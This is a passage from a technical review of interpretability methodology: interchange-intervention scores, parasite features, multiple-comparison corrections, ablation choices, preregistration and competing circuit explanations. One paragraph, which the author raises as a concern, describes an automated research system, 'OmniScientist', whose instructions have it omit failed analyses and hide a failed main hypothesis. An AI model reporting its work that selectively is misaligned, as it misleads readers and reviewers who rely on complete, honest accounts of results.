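Suppose a researcher tests two maps on 10,000 swaps with yes-or-no answers, and one has an IIA of 0.95 and the other 0.99. Correcting the mistakes takes about 2,860 bits for the first map and about 810 for the second, so the second is preferable if describing it takes less than about 2,050 extra bits. With a million swaps the allowance grows to about 205,000 bits, so a map that is too complex for a small study can be acceptable in a large one. This is reasonable for predicting the results of swaps but less reasonable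 for testing what the network computes, because a lookup table in the map does not become part of the network when more data are collected.

Penalizing complex maps assumes that the simpler of two maps is more likely to describe what the network does, and that someone can decide how large the penalty should be. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide this. A researcher can partly avoid the problem by fitting maps of each size to both the trained network and an untrained one. In the largest Pythia model, the most complex map scored almost the same on both, so its score revealed nothing about training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training progressed, so their scores contain some information about what the network had learned.

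### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The lookup table in the proof would not work on an input missing from the table. This suggests accepting complex maps only if they generalize, and one of the experiments on Pythia supports this. In the main IOI experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map no longer worked on the model with random weights. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and a rotation still scored reasonably high.

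This is the most encouraging result in the paper. It also shows that the perfect scores on untrained models depended on familiar names, so those scores belong in the second row of the table above. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that questions about implementation are best studied in terms of generalization and prediction.

The requirement relies on researchers being able to tell which kinds of new input matter. Splitting the data by name exposed a problem with splitting it by sentence, which had seemed fair. The requirement also relies on the assumption that only a real mechanism will carry over to new inputs, which later work on linear maps has cast doubt on.

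### The dispute over subspace patching

The simplest solution is to allow only linear maps, usually rotations. This assumes that networks store the relevant variables along directions, which is often a good approximation but has known exceptions. It also assumes that the network uses any direction that has the right effect.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) challenged the second assumption. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the construction behind that challenge, which needs only two numbers in a layer. Suppose the first is −1 when the left pair differs and 1 when it matches, but later layers do not use it. The second can change the answer, but it is 0 on every input. Swapping either number alone between inputs leaves the answer unchanged.

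Now we swap along the diagonal between them, with a base at (−1, 0) and a source at (1, 0). The difference is (2, 0), and the part of it along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the base moves to (0, 1). The second number changes from 0 to 1, which may change the answer. The swap uses information that the network does not use to activate a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

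Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in the same year (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers). They argued that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that have no effect on later layers. For example, suppose a second network stores "false" as (−1, −1) and "true" as (1, 1), and its later layers use only the second number. This network really does store the variable along the diagonal, even though the first number has no effect on later layers. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply also included the argument that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap and depend on what one means by a cause.

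The two examples suggest that both sides are partly right. The direction is the same in both networks, so the fact that it includes an ignored component cannot show whether the swap is genuine. But swapping the second number alone does reveal a difference between the networks, since it changes the answer only in the second.

### Activations outside the normal range

Another difference is that the swap produces (1, 1) in the second network, which ordinary inputs also produce, but (0, 1) in the first, which no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies swaps like the one in the first network, which activate directions that are inactive when the network runs normally. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, the paper separates harmless cases, in which the unusual part of the activations does not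 affect the output, from "pernicious" ones, in which the swap triggers hidden pathways by pushing the network outside its normal range of states.

Checking whether swapped activations resemble ordinary ones is therefore a sensible precaution. It would catch the first network, but not necessarily what Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a parasite feature, where the map joins two unrelated directions that are both active in ordinary use.

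Their main example is a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. If a layer holds gender as −1 or 1 and grammatical number as −1 (singular) or 1 (plural), and the verb depends only on number, then "the man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). A linear, reversible map can recode each pair as (gender, number − gender). Replacing the first recoded coordinate of "the man" with that of "the woman" and translating back gives (1, 1), so the network produces a plural verb. The swap appears to show that gender controls the verb. The resulting activations are also normal, since "the women" would produce them.

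A rotation would have moved the grammatical number only half as far, to 0, because it cannot magnify the difference between the two genders. Linear maps in general can magnify it by some factor k, and this is the basis of a theorem in *Parasite Features*. The map succeeds if there is a k with

$$\frac{\text{shift needed to change the answer}}{\text{distance between the two groups}} \;<\; k \;<\; \frac{\text{shift that leaves the answer unchanged}}{\text{spread within a group}}$$

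If the groups are 2 apart and changing the answer takes a shift of more than 4, k must be more than 2. If inputs within a group differ by up to 0.1 and the answer stays the same only for shifts below 0.5, k must be less than 5. Any k between 2 and 5 then works, whether or not the network connects the two directions. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

This is an argument for limiting how far a linear map can stretch the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation so that only linear maps that never lengthen a vector are allowed. This limit makes parasite features harder to construct but cannot exclude them all, because rotations also satisfy it.

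Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find parasite features in real models. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear map of two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1b, a swap fitted to the false gender rule strongly affected verbs in held-out sentences. Held-out testing does not expose the problem, because the model represents gender in new sentences too. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

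The other main example, two-digit addition in Llama-3.1, is less contrived. Rotations had largely failed to find the carried one, as the *MIB* scores showed. The more flexible map did much better, but a further test suggested that it had not found the missing variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations across the plane of the two fitted coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. The diagonal that separated sums with a carry from sums without was not the one that changed the answer by ten. When they fitted a map to subject-verb agreement, the same direction separated the inputs and changed the output.

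They then removed the two coordinates from the model. Its accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average. If the ±0.13 they report for the random directions is a standard deviation, the drop is about two and a half times as large, so the coordinates may contribute a little. But a model that relied on them for carrying should have done far worse, unless other components took over, which they acknowledge is possible.

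Another way to check a fitted alignment is to fit the same kind of map to a few rules that the network certainly does not follow. Sutter, Yao and colleagues did this with false rules in which a carry changes the sum by some amount other than ten, and these fits also succeeded. No sensible method of addition follows such a rule, so success with ten is weak evidence that the model carries in the way the algorithm does. The model may still represent the carried one in a non-linear form that these maps cannot find. The check takes little work and is needed even when IIA on held-out data is high.

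## Multiple comparisons and selective reporting

Distributed alignment search looks for the best directions within one layer. Researchers usually also search across layers, word positions and algorithms, and report the combination with the highest score. That score is partly due to chance, which inflates it more as researchers try more combinations.

### Counting the tests

Suppose an experimenter tests 5 algorithms on a network with 12 layers and inputs with 10 positions. Each combination of layer, position and algorithm is a candidate, so she has 12 × 10 × 5 = 600 candidates. She runs 200 interventions on each, which is realistic because *Circuit Condensation* used 200 prompt pairs per run. Suppose also that every candidate is useless and agrees with the network half the time.

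Suppose 600 useless candidates are each tested on 200 trials with a 50% chance of success. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best candidate will typically have 122 successes, or 61%. Taken alone, that result would have a p-value of about 0.001 and a 95% interval of 54% to 68%, so it would seem to rule out chance. An ordinary test at the 5% level requires only 113 successes, and about 23 of the 600 candidates will reach that.

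The real number of tests is often larger. Trying three metrics and five random seeds turns 600 combinations into 9,000. Searching for sets of components adds far more. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) shortlisted 192 attention heads, cut the list to 48, and then searched for a set of up to 12. There are about 70 billion ways to choose 12 heads from 48. The search tries only a tiny fraction of them, but it favours sets that score well, so the effective number of tests is unknown. The study dealt with this by scoring the chosen set on a separate batch of inputs.

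### Corrections and what they control

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 600 tests, each must reach a p-value of 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, which takes 127 successes (63.5%). The chance that at least one useless candidate passes is then at most 5%. The required success rate rises slowly with the number of tests, reaching only 66% at 9,000. However, the correction also makes it more likely that real findings will be missed. A candidate with a true IIA of 0.60 would pass a single uncorrected test 86% of the time, but the corrected one only 17% of the time.

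Shi and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction in their minimality test, and the correction makes a circuit more likely to pass. Rejecting the null in this test identifies a connection as unnecessary. Because the correction divides the error rate by the number of connections, the test is more lenient on each connection when the circuit is larger.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts a few false positives in exchange for more discoveries. It controls the false discovery rate, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as

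$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\#\,\text{false discoveries}}{\#\,\text{total discoveries}}\right]$$

The experimenter sorts her m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where q is the rate she will tolerate. She then accepts the first k candidates. Suppose 40 of the 600 candidates have a true IIA of 0.65 and the rest are useless. Bonferroni would find about 28 of the 40, usually with no false positives. With q at 5%, Benjamini-Hochberg would accept candidates with about 120 successes or more, and would find about 38 of the 40 along with one or two useless ones. The guarantee covers the list as a whole. It lapses if she picks her favourite entry and reports only that one.

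A permutation test of the maximum estimates how high the best score would be if every candidate were useless. Suppose a researcher tests 600 candidates on the same 200 interventions and records +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. For each intervention, she flips a coin and, on heads, reverses the signs of all 600 results. She then recalculates every candidate's score and records the highest. Repeating this 999 times gives the distribution of best scores expected by chance, provided that chance results are symmetric around zero. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a permutation test to keep the chance of any false positive at 5% while looking for influential attention heads in Llama-3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads.

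She can also pick her best candidate and test it again on fresh interventions. Since this is one test, 113 successes are enough, and the new score has no upward bias from the search. Retesting several candidates is safer, because a real one will not always score highest. If she retests the best ten with 200 interventions each and corrects for ten tests, a lone candidate with a true IIA of 0.60 passes both stages about 45% of the time, compared with 17% under Bonferroni. This adds only 2,000 interventions to the original 120,000.

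*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) picked the five heads, out of 144, whose removal most affected a copying task, and measured them again on held-out data. Their average effect was 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), and none of 1,000 random draws of heads matched it. The effect was therefore real, but it was not shown to be specific to copying. Subtracting the heads' effect on arithmetic left 0.139 nats, which was within the range for random heads. Held-out data corrects for picking heads that scored high by chance, but the chosen heads may still matter for some more general reason.

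When results arrive one at a time, researchers can correct for multiple comparisons with e-values. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, such as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar in a betting confidence sequence. Rejecting the null hypothesis for a single score at the 5% level requires an e-value of 20, and a Bonferroni correction for 600 candidates raises this to 12,000. If the gambler bets against a score of 50% with a stake of 0.5, each success multiplies the e-value by 1.25 and each failure by 0.75. A candidate with a true IIA of 0.65 then typically needs about 70 interventions to reach 20 and 210 to reach 12,000. A procedure that controls the false discovery rate instead accepts the k candidates with the largest e-values if each is at least 12,000/k. If k is 40, the threshold is 300, which typically takes about 130 interventions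 to reach. Asiaee used betting to certify individual scores and names this control of the false discovery rate as the next step, because Bonferroni loses the most power when researchers scan many components.

Neighbouring layers and positions often hold similar information, so their scores tend to be correlated. In the extreme case where all ten positions in each layer give identical results, the 600 tests amount to only 60 distinct tests.

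| Remedy | What it limits | Effect of correlated candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false positive | Still valid, but stricter than necessary |
| Permutation of the maximum | Chance of any false positive | Adjusts automatically; 123 successes instead of 127 in the extreme case |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected share of false discoveries | Valid for independent tests and many positively correlated ones; for arbitrary dependence, q must shrink about sevenfold with 600 tests |
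| Fresh sample | Error rate for the chosen candidates | None, if the new inputs are independent of the old |
| E-values | Either kind of error, with continuous checking | Valid under any dependence |

Correlation also makes the number of false discoveries less predictable. If one useless position passes the test by chance, its neighbours probably pass too, so a study may have no false discoveries or a whole cluster of them.

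### The choice of ablation

All these methods assume that the score measures the right thing. If 90% of left pairs are equal, a useless alignment for hierarchical equality has an IIA of 0.82, or 164 successes out of 200. A test against 50% gives this result a p-value far below one in a trillion, even after multiplying by 600 to correct for the number of candidates. All 600 useless candidates would pass, and more data would make the false result look stronger.

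Faithfulness scores have a similar weakness, because they depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, broke the method down into six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths
- what to use as replacement values
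- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

The options they list multiply to 384 combinations, though many make little sense. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

Miller and colleagues then varied three choices in how the IOI circuit was tested. The original 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages at specific token positions. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Depending on the combination, the circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. The version with connections and specific positions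 had a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. That result is awkward because this version comes closest to the original study's hypothesis.

The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong name by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's differences are 3 and 1. The circuit's average difference is 89% of the model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The original study used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores. On individual prompts the percentages sometimes reached tens of thousands, presumably because the model's logit difference was close to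 zero.

Miller and colleagues also tested a compiled Tracr network whose program they knew. In this network, which calculates the proportion of "x" tokens, one connection carries only information about token positions. The connection belongs in the circuit if ablation means setting its value to zero, which destroys that information, but not if ablation means replacing its value with one from another input, which changes nothing because token positions are the same in every input. An earlier benchmark counted the connection as part of the correct circuit but tested three search algorithms that used values from other inputs, so all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to match the ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

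They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted. This is a good reason not to look for a single correct ablation, but it also means that a researcher who tries several and reports the best score has changed the question without saying so. Nothing suggests that the IOI researchers did this, and a version they didn't use would have given them more than 100%. But the differences between ablations are much larger than the 11 points that luck added in the example with 600 candidates.

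The choice of replacement values in an ablation can decide whether a result is significant. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits found with rare words contain connections that are especially useful for rare words, and likewise for common words, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. When the replacement values came from another prompt, they found a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which was significant in all five models. When they used averages, the advantage was not significant in any model. They reported both versions, along with a third that used zeros, and concluded that the advantage probably came from the ablation. A researcher who ran only the first version would have found a significant result in every model and had no sign that it depended on the replacement values.

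*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports results for three interventions on each of six models and applies a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 18, of which 14 remained significant. For Llama-3.1-70B, the corrected p-value was 0.87 when the study replaced attention heads' outputs with averages and 0.00035 when it removed a direction from the activations. The study attributes the nonsignificant result to ablating under 1% of the heads. That may be right, but readers can judge this explanation only because the table includes that result.

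### Selection that no formula sees

A correction for multiple comparisons must count every test the researcher ran, including those she doesn't report. Suppose she runs 120 tests on each of five candidate algorithms, drops the four algorithms that fail, and corrects only for the 120 tests of the fifth. If the network implements none of the five and their results are independent, the chance that at least one would have produced a significant result under this correction is about 23%, although her paper will imply 5%.

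A researcher may mislead herself even without running extra tests. If she chooses a metric, threshold or subset after looking at the data, she might have chosen differently had the data come out differently. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* warns that the effective number of tests is then much larger than the number reported. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds that the choices multiply, since each prompt wording can be combined with each model, setting and metric.

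Automated research could make selective reporting routine. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that runs experiments and writes papers. Its instructions require it to correct for every statistical test it ran, a stricter standard than many human researchers follow. They also require it to lead with the strongest result that remains significant after correction and to omit failed analyses, including a failed main analysis. Readers of such a paper could see correctly adjusted p-values and never learn that the original hypothesis failed.

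Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. Its main group had 16 results, of which seven were significant before correction and six after Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni. The result that lost significance came from a control that should have shown no effect. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) makes no correction across its four preregistered hypotheses, because each addresses a separate question. That is defensible, particularly as three of the hypotheses had to hold in all nine versions of the experiment, which is less likely to happen by chance than holding in one.

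### What to borrow from psychology and neuroscience

Psychologists and neuroscientists faced the same problems earlier, and the dead salmon study was part of their response. Besides correcting for multiple comparisons, they adopted preregistration, in which researchers write down their hypotheses, metrics and decision rules before seeing the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, which removes the incentive to hide failures.

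Some interpretability researchers now preregister. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied whether the effect of a name mover head on the IOI answer stays the same when an earlier head changes. In their first analysis, the median change was only 2.6% of the effect's typical size. They then preregistered two limits on the change and repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts. The change stayed within both limits in all eight sentence templates. They still call the finding exploratory, partly because their comparison with other heads was unresolved.

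Li and Sreedhar (2026) give an example of honest scoring in *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of how small language models learn and then lose a rule, such as continuing "Sue cried because" with "she". They committed their predictions before reading the data and reported one that missed by 0.008 as a failure. They also discarded a result that would have counted as a success, because the intervention had damaged unrelated abilities. But their analyses of individual attention heads, the part of the study closest to a circuit claim, were exploratory and received no verdict, so they had the least protection against selective reporting.

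Preregistered predictions sometimes fail. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of feature geometry in the language model Gemma, found the opposite of what it had predicted. Of the 14 predictions in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a paper on merging models, 7 held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) preregistered a grid of 18,480 analyses and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome. One search method failed to run, which left 15,840 analyses.

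Preregistration is weaker evidence in this field than in psychology. Recruiting people takes weeks and leaves records, whereas a researcher can run an IOI experiment in minutes, see the result, and then write the plan, so the plan's date does not prove that it was written blind. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompts rather than circuits, acknowledges that only its own private repository records when the plan was fixed. Many researchers have also examined GPT-2 small on IOI so closely that few predictions about it are blind.

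Psychologists have to recruit new participants for a fresh confirmation sample, but interpretability researchers can often generate thousands of new prompts and run them on the same model. Someone else can even generate the prompts after the claim is public. This makes separate exploratory and confirmatory samples the most useful practice to borrow. Registered reports would suit replications of well-known circuits, where reviewers could settle the ablation and the baseline before anyone knows which choice favors the claim. They fit less easily into a field that publishes mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines.

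### Should exploratory work pay these costs?

Many researchers would object that nobody could have preregistered the IOI circuit, because its discoverers had to look through the model to find out what was there. Strict corrections would also miss real but moderate effects, like the candidate that passes a Bonferroni-corrected test only 17% of the time. Some discoveries also happen by accident. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) preregistered many of its tests of automated explanation scoring, but it found by chance, while replicating another tool, that the tool's training and test data overlapped.

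*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of model behaviour, reports 18 tests at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons. It argues that a mechanical correction would not make it more honest, since it already gives effect sizes and standard errors and says what would be needed to confirm its results. This is a fair argument for reporting uncorrected results, because readers who know about all 18 tests can correct for them. It is less convincing as a reason to believe any one of the results. If the tests were independent and every null hypothesis were true, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 60%. The study also discloses that it reran two of the tests on more data because the first results were borderline.

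The objection holds for the search, where a researcher can explore freely, list what she tried, and call the result a hypothesis. It doesn't hold for a later claim that the network implements the algorithm. To support that claim, she can fix the alignment, metric, ablation and threshold in advance, then run 200 new interventions. In the example with 600 candidates, this would add less than 0.2% to the compute used in the search.

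## Different algorithms that pass the same test

A fresh sample can confirm an algorithm's score, but another algorithm might score just as well on it. In the hierarchical equality task, the usual algorithm and the alternative that stores only the left equality predict the same answer for all 6,561 swaps of the left equality, so passing all of them would not be evidence for one algorithm over the other.

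More generally, let d be the share of interventions, under the chosen intervention distribution, on which algorithms A and B predict different answers. If a researcher scores both on the same interventions, then

$$\left|\mathrm{IIA}_A-\mathrm{IIA}_B\right|\le d$$

because an intervention on which they agree counts for both or against both. If d is zero, more interventions of the same kind will narrow the error bars on the score and do nothing to decide between A and B. If d is 0.01, more interventions do help, but slowly. A random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none that separates the two. Often the comparison doesn't get even this far, because A and B place their variables in different parts of the network and the researcher tests each algorithm only in its own place.

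In the example, a separating swap has to involve the right pair. Suppose that pair matches in both base and source. If the layer still holds x3 and x4 individually, copying x3 alone can create a mismatch, but if it holds only the right equality, no such swap can change the answer. Geiger and colleagues used this kind of split to show that BERT was storing two words instead of the relation between them.

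Sometimes no single swap can distinguish two algorithms. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) describes two models of the same system. In both, a signal C switches on A1, and A1 and C help to switch on A2. The outcome needs A1, A2 and C in the first model, but only A2 and C in the second. Both models also depend on chance events. Setting A1 alone gives the same results in both models because switching A1 off also switches A2 off. Setting A2 alone does too, because A1 is on whenever C is. A difference appears only when a researcher switches A1 off and A2 on together, in which case the outcome never occurs in the first model but sometimes occurs in the second.

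### Every explanation of a very small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to consist of simpler logic gates that together compute XOR, along with each gate's location in the network.

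They searched in two directions. In the first, they ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activations. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms, tried assigning their gates to every group of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 1 (after discarding redundant versions).

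The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The second search found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each algorithm. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so sampling luck can't explain these results. The flexible alignment maps discussed earlier can't explain them either, because the assignments used plain groups of neurons.

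As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity.

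The largest counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the circuit search did not require circuits to be minimal. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit therefore produces another perfect circuit. A test with only four inputs is also easy to pass. But neither point accounts for the most important result here, that two different algorithms had perfect interchange scores in the same network.

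Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, and they also examined one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so the number of rival explanations for a claim like the one about IOI is unknown.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

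Two research teams reached different conclusions about the same kind of network trained on the same task, which was to combine two permutations (reorderings) of five objects. The 120 permutations form the group S5, and pairing them gives 14,400 possible inputs. The networks had a single hidden layer and learned the task perfectly or almost perfectly.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation ρ turns each permutation into a matrix, such that multiplying the matrices gives the same result as combining the permutations. According to their account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

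$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an algorithm that involves no matrix multiplication. It uses cosets, which here are sets such as "all permutations that put object 1 in position 5". One input permutation moves object 1 to some intermediate place, and the other moves the object at some place to position 5. If the two places are the same, the combined permutation belongs to the set. A neuron can check this by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places for one input, and the opposite numbers for the other. The numbers cancel exactly when the places match.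 Otherwise, the neuron (or a partner with the signs reversed) fires and rules out every answer in the set. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify the answer.

Both teams had substantial evidence. Chughtai and colleagues found that the scores predicted from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the part of the hidden activations that corresponds to the larger product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks and found that nearly all neurons took almost constant values within the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the few neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks.

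Much of the first team's evidence could not distinguish the two algorithms. For the main representation that Chughtai and colleagues found, the trace equals the number of positions in which c agrees with the right answer, minus 1. If the right answer is 1 2 3 4 5, the right answer scores 4 and the candidate 1 2 3 5 4 scores 2. An idealized coset algorithm that counts how many of the 25 sets contain both c and the right answer gives them 5 and 3. Its score is always 1 higher than the trace, so both algorithms rank all 120 candidates identically on every input, and comparing more logits cannot distinguish them. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this link.

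The hidden layer is more informative, because the representation algorithm does not predict that neurons are constant on cosets. Stander and colleagues also found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except for one representation whose matrices are just 1 and −1. Matrix multiplication was the weakest part of Chughtai and colleagues' account, because they had not explained how the neurons could carry it out.

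Stander and colleagues then tested their account with interventions and got the results they predicted. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the Wu who led the Alpaca study) repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups that could supply useful cosets, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

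| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons output absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

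Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Stander and colleagues had emphasized the switch to absolute values, which sharply reduced the loss, because the representation algorithm did not predict this. But the loss fell in the other group too. A neuron normally outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, which equals half of x plus half of its absolute value. According to Wu and colleagues, the first halves cancel across neurons, so switching to absolute values doubles the useful signal. The interventions could have refuted the coset algorithm, but the results were only weak evidence for it.

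Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both teams' observations. In a typical network, the matrices of the main representation shuffle a fixed set of five vectors among themselves, and each neuron measures where the inputs send a pair of these vectors. Such a neuron is built from the entries of the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also constant on cosets, because all the permutations in a coset send a given vector to the same place. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together.

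Another approach is to study how training produces the algorithm. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealized version of training mathematically and shows how features based on representations emerge. Its complete description covers only groups in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, so it doesn't apply to the dispute over S5, where the order does matter.

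### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Wu and colleagues also graded the explanations by how well each could be used to prove that a network is accurate. The proof works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate a lower bound M on the idealized network's lead, meaning how far the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit.
3. Calculate an upper bound E on how much the differences between the real and idealized weights could reduce that lead.
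4. Count the inputs for which M is greater than E. The real network must be right on all of them.

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr_{x,y}\big[M(x,y)>E(x,y)\big]$$

Running the network on all 14,400 inputs would give its accuracy directly, so the proof is useful mainly as a test of the explanation. A good explanation should make the proof faster than this exhaustive check. In Wu and colleagues' explanation, the idealized lead is the same for every input, so one run is enough to calculate it. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for the exhaustive check.

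Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on S5. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as neurons missing for some pairs of vectors. Using the coset explanation, they could guarantee only 0% for every network, because it leaves several things unspecified, including exactly which numbers the neurons use, and they had to assume the worst case for each. They could not get a useful guarantee from the representation algorithm either.

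The proof covers every input, so unlike a sample of interventions it has no sampling error. Gaps in an explanation also weaken the guarantee, whereas an intervention score may not reflect them. But a poor guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the bounds may be too loose, and Wu and colleagues accept that the coset account contains real insights despite scoring zero. They therefore see the two methods as complementary, with interventions better at refuting an explanation and proofs better at supporting one.

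A proof of accuracy doesn't rule out other explanations, since two different ones could both yield good bounds. It is also unclear how well the method would scale. On a network with one hidden layer, it was three times faster than checking everything, and it fully explained only about half the cases.

### Choosing interventions on which the candidates disagree

The most direct way to choose between algorithms is to find interventions on which they disagree. This often takes little computation, because a researcher can work out each algorithm's predictions without running the network. If two algorithms disagree on 2% of the 6,561 swaps in hierarchical equality, she can test the network on only those roughly 131 swaps. Fifty of them are as informative for choosing between the algorithms as 2,500 random swaps. When the output is yes or no, the network's answer on each one matches exactly one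 of the two algorithms. An algorithm's pass rate on these swaps is not its IIA, because they were not chosen at random.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* turns this idea into a procedure with a guarantee. In its task, each image contains three handwritten digits. The first digit selects the left one of the other two if it is below 5, and the right one otherwise. The network must determine whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In ordinary images, high digits are reddish and low ones greenish, so a network can succeed by reading either shape or colour.

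The study shows why additional ordinary images don't help. It trained standard image networks on different numbers of examples, then changed one digit or its colour and counted how often the networks broke the shape rule.

| Training images | Error after an edit, colour always matches size | Error after an edit, one digit in ten has a random colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 8.7% |
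| 60,000 | 26.5% | 3.2% |

With sixty times as much data, the error stays the same in the first case, where no image separates shape from colour, but falls in the second, where some images do.

To audit a trained network, the procedure starts with a set of candidate algorithms that fit the ordinary images. In a simplified version with only red and green ink, the network's reading of each digit could depend on its shape, its colour, both together, or either one. That gives 4³ = 64 candidates. The procedure then repeats three steps:

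1. Find the cheapest permitted intervention on which at least two surviving candidates disagree.
2. Run it on the network.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong answer.

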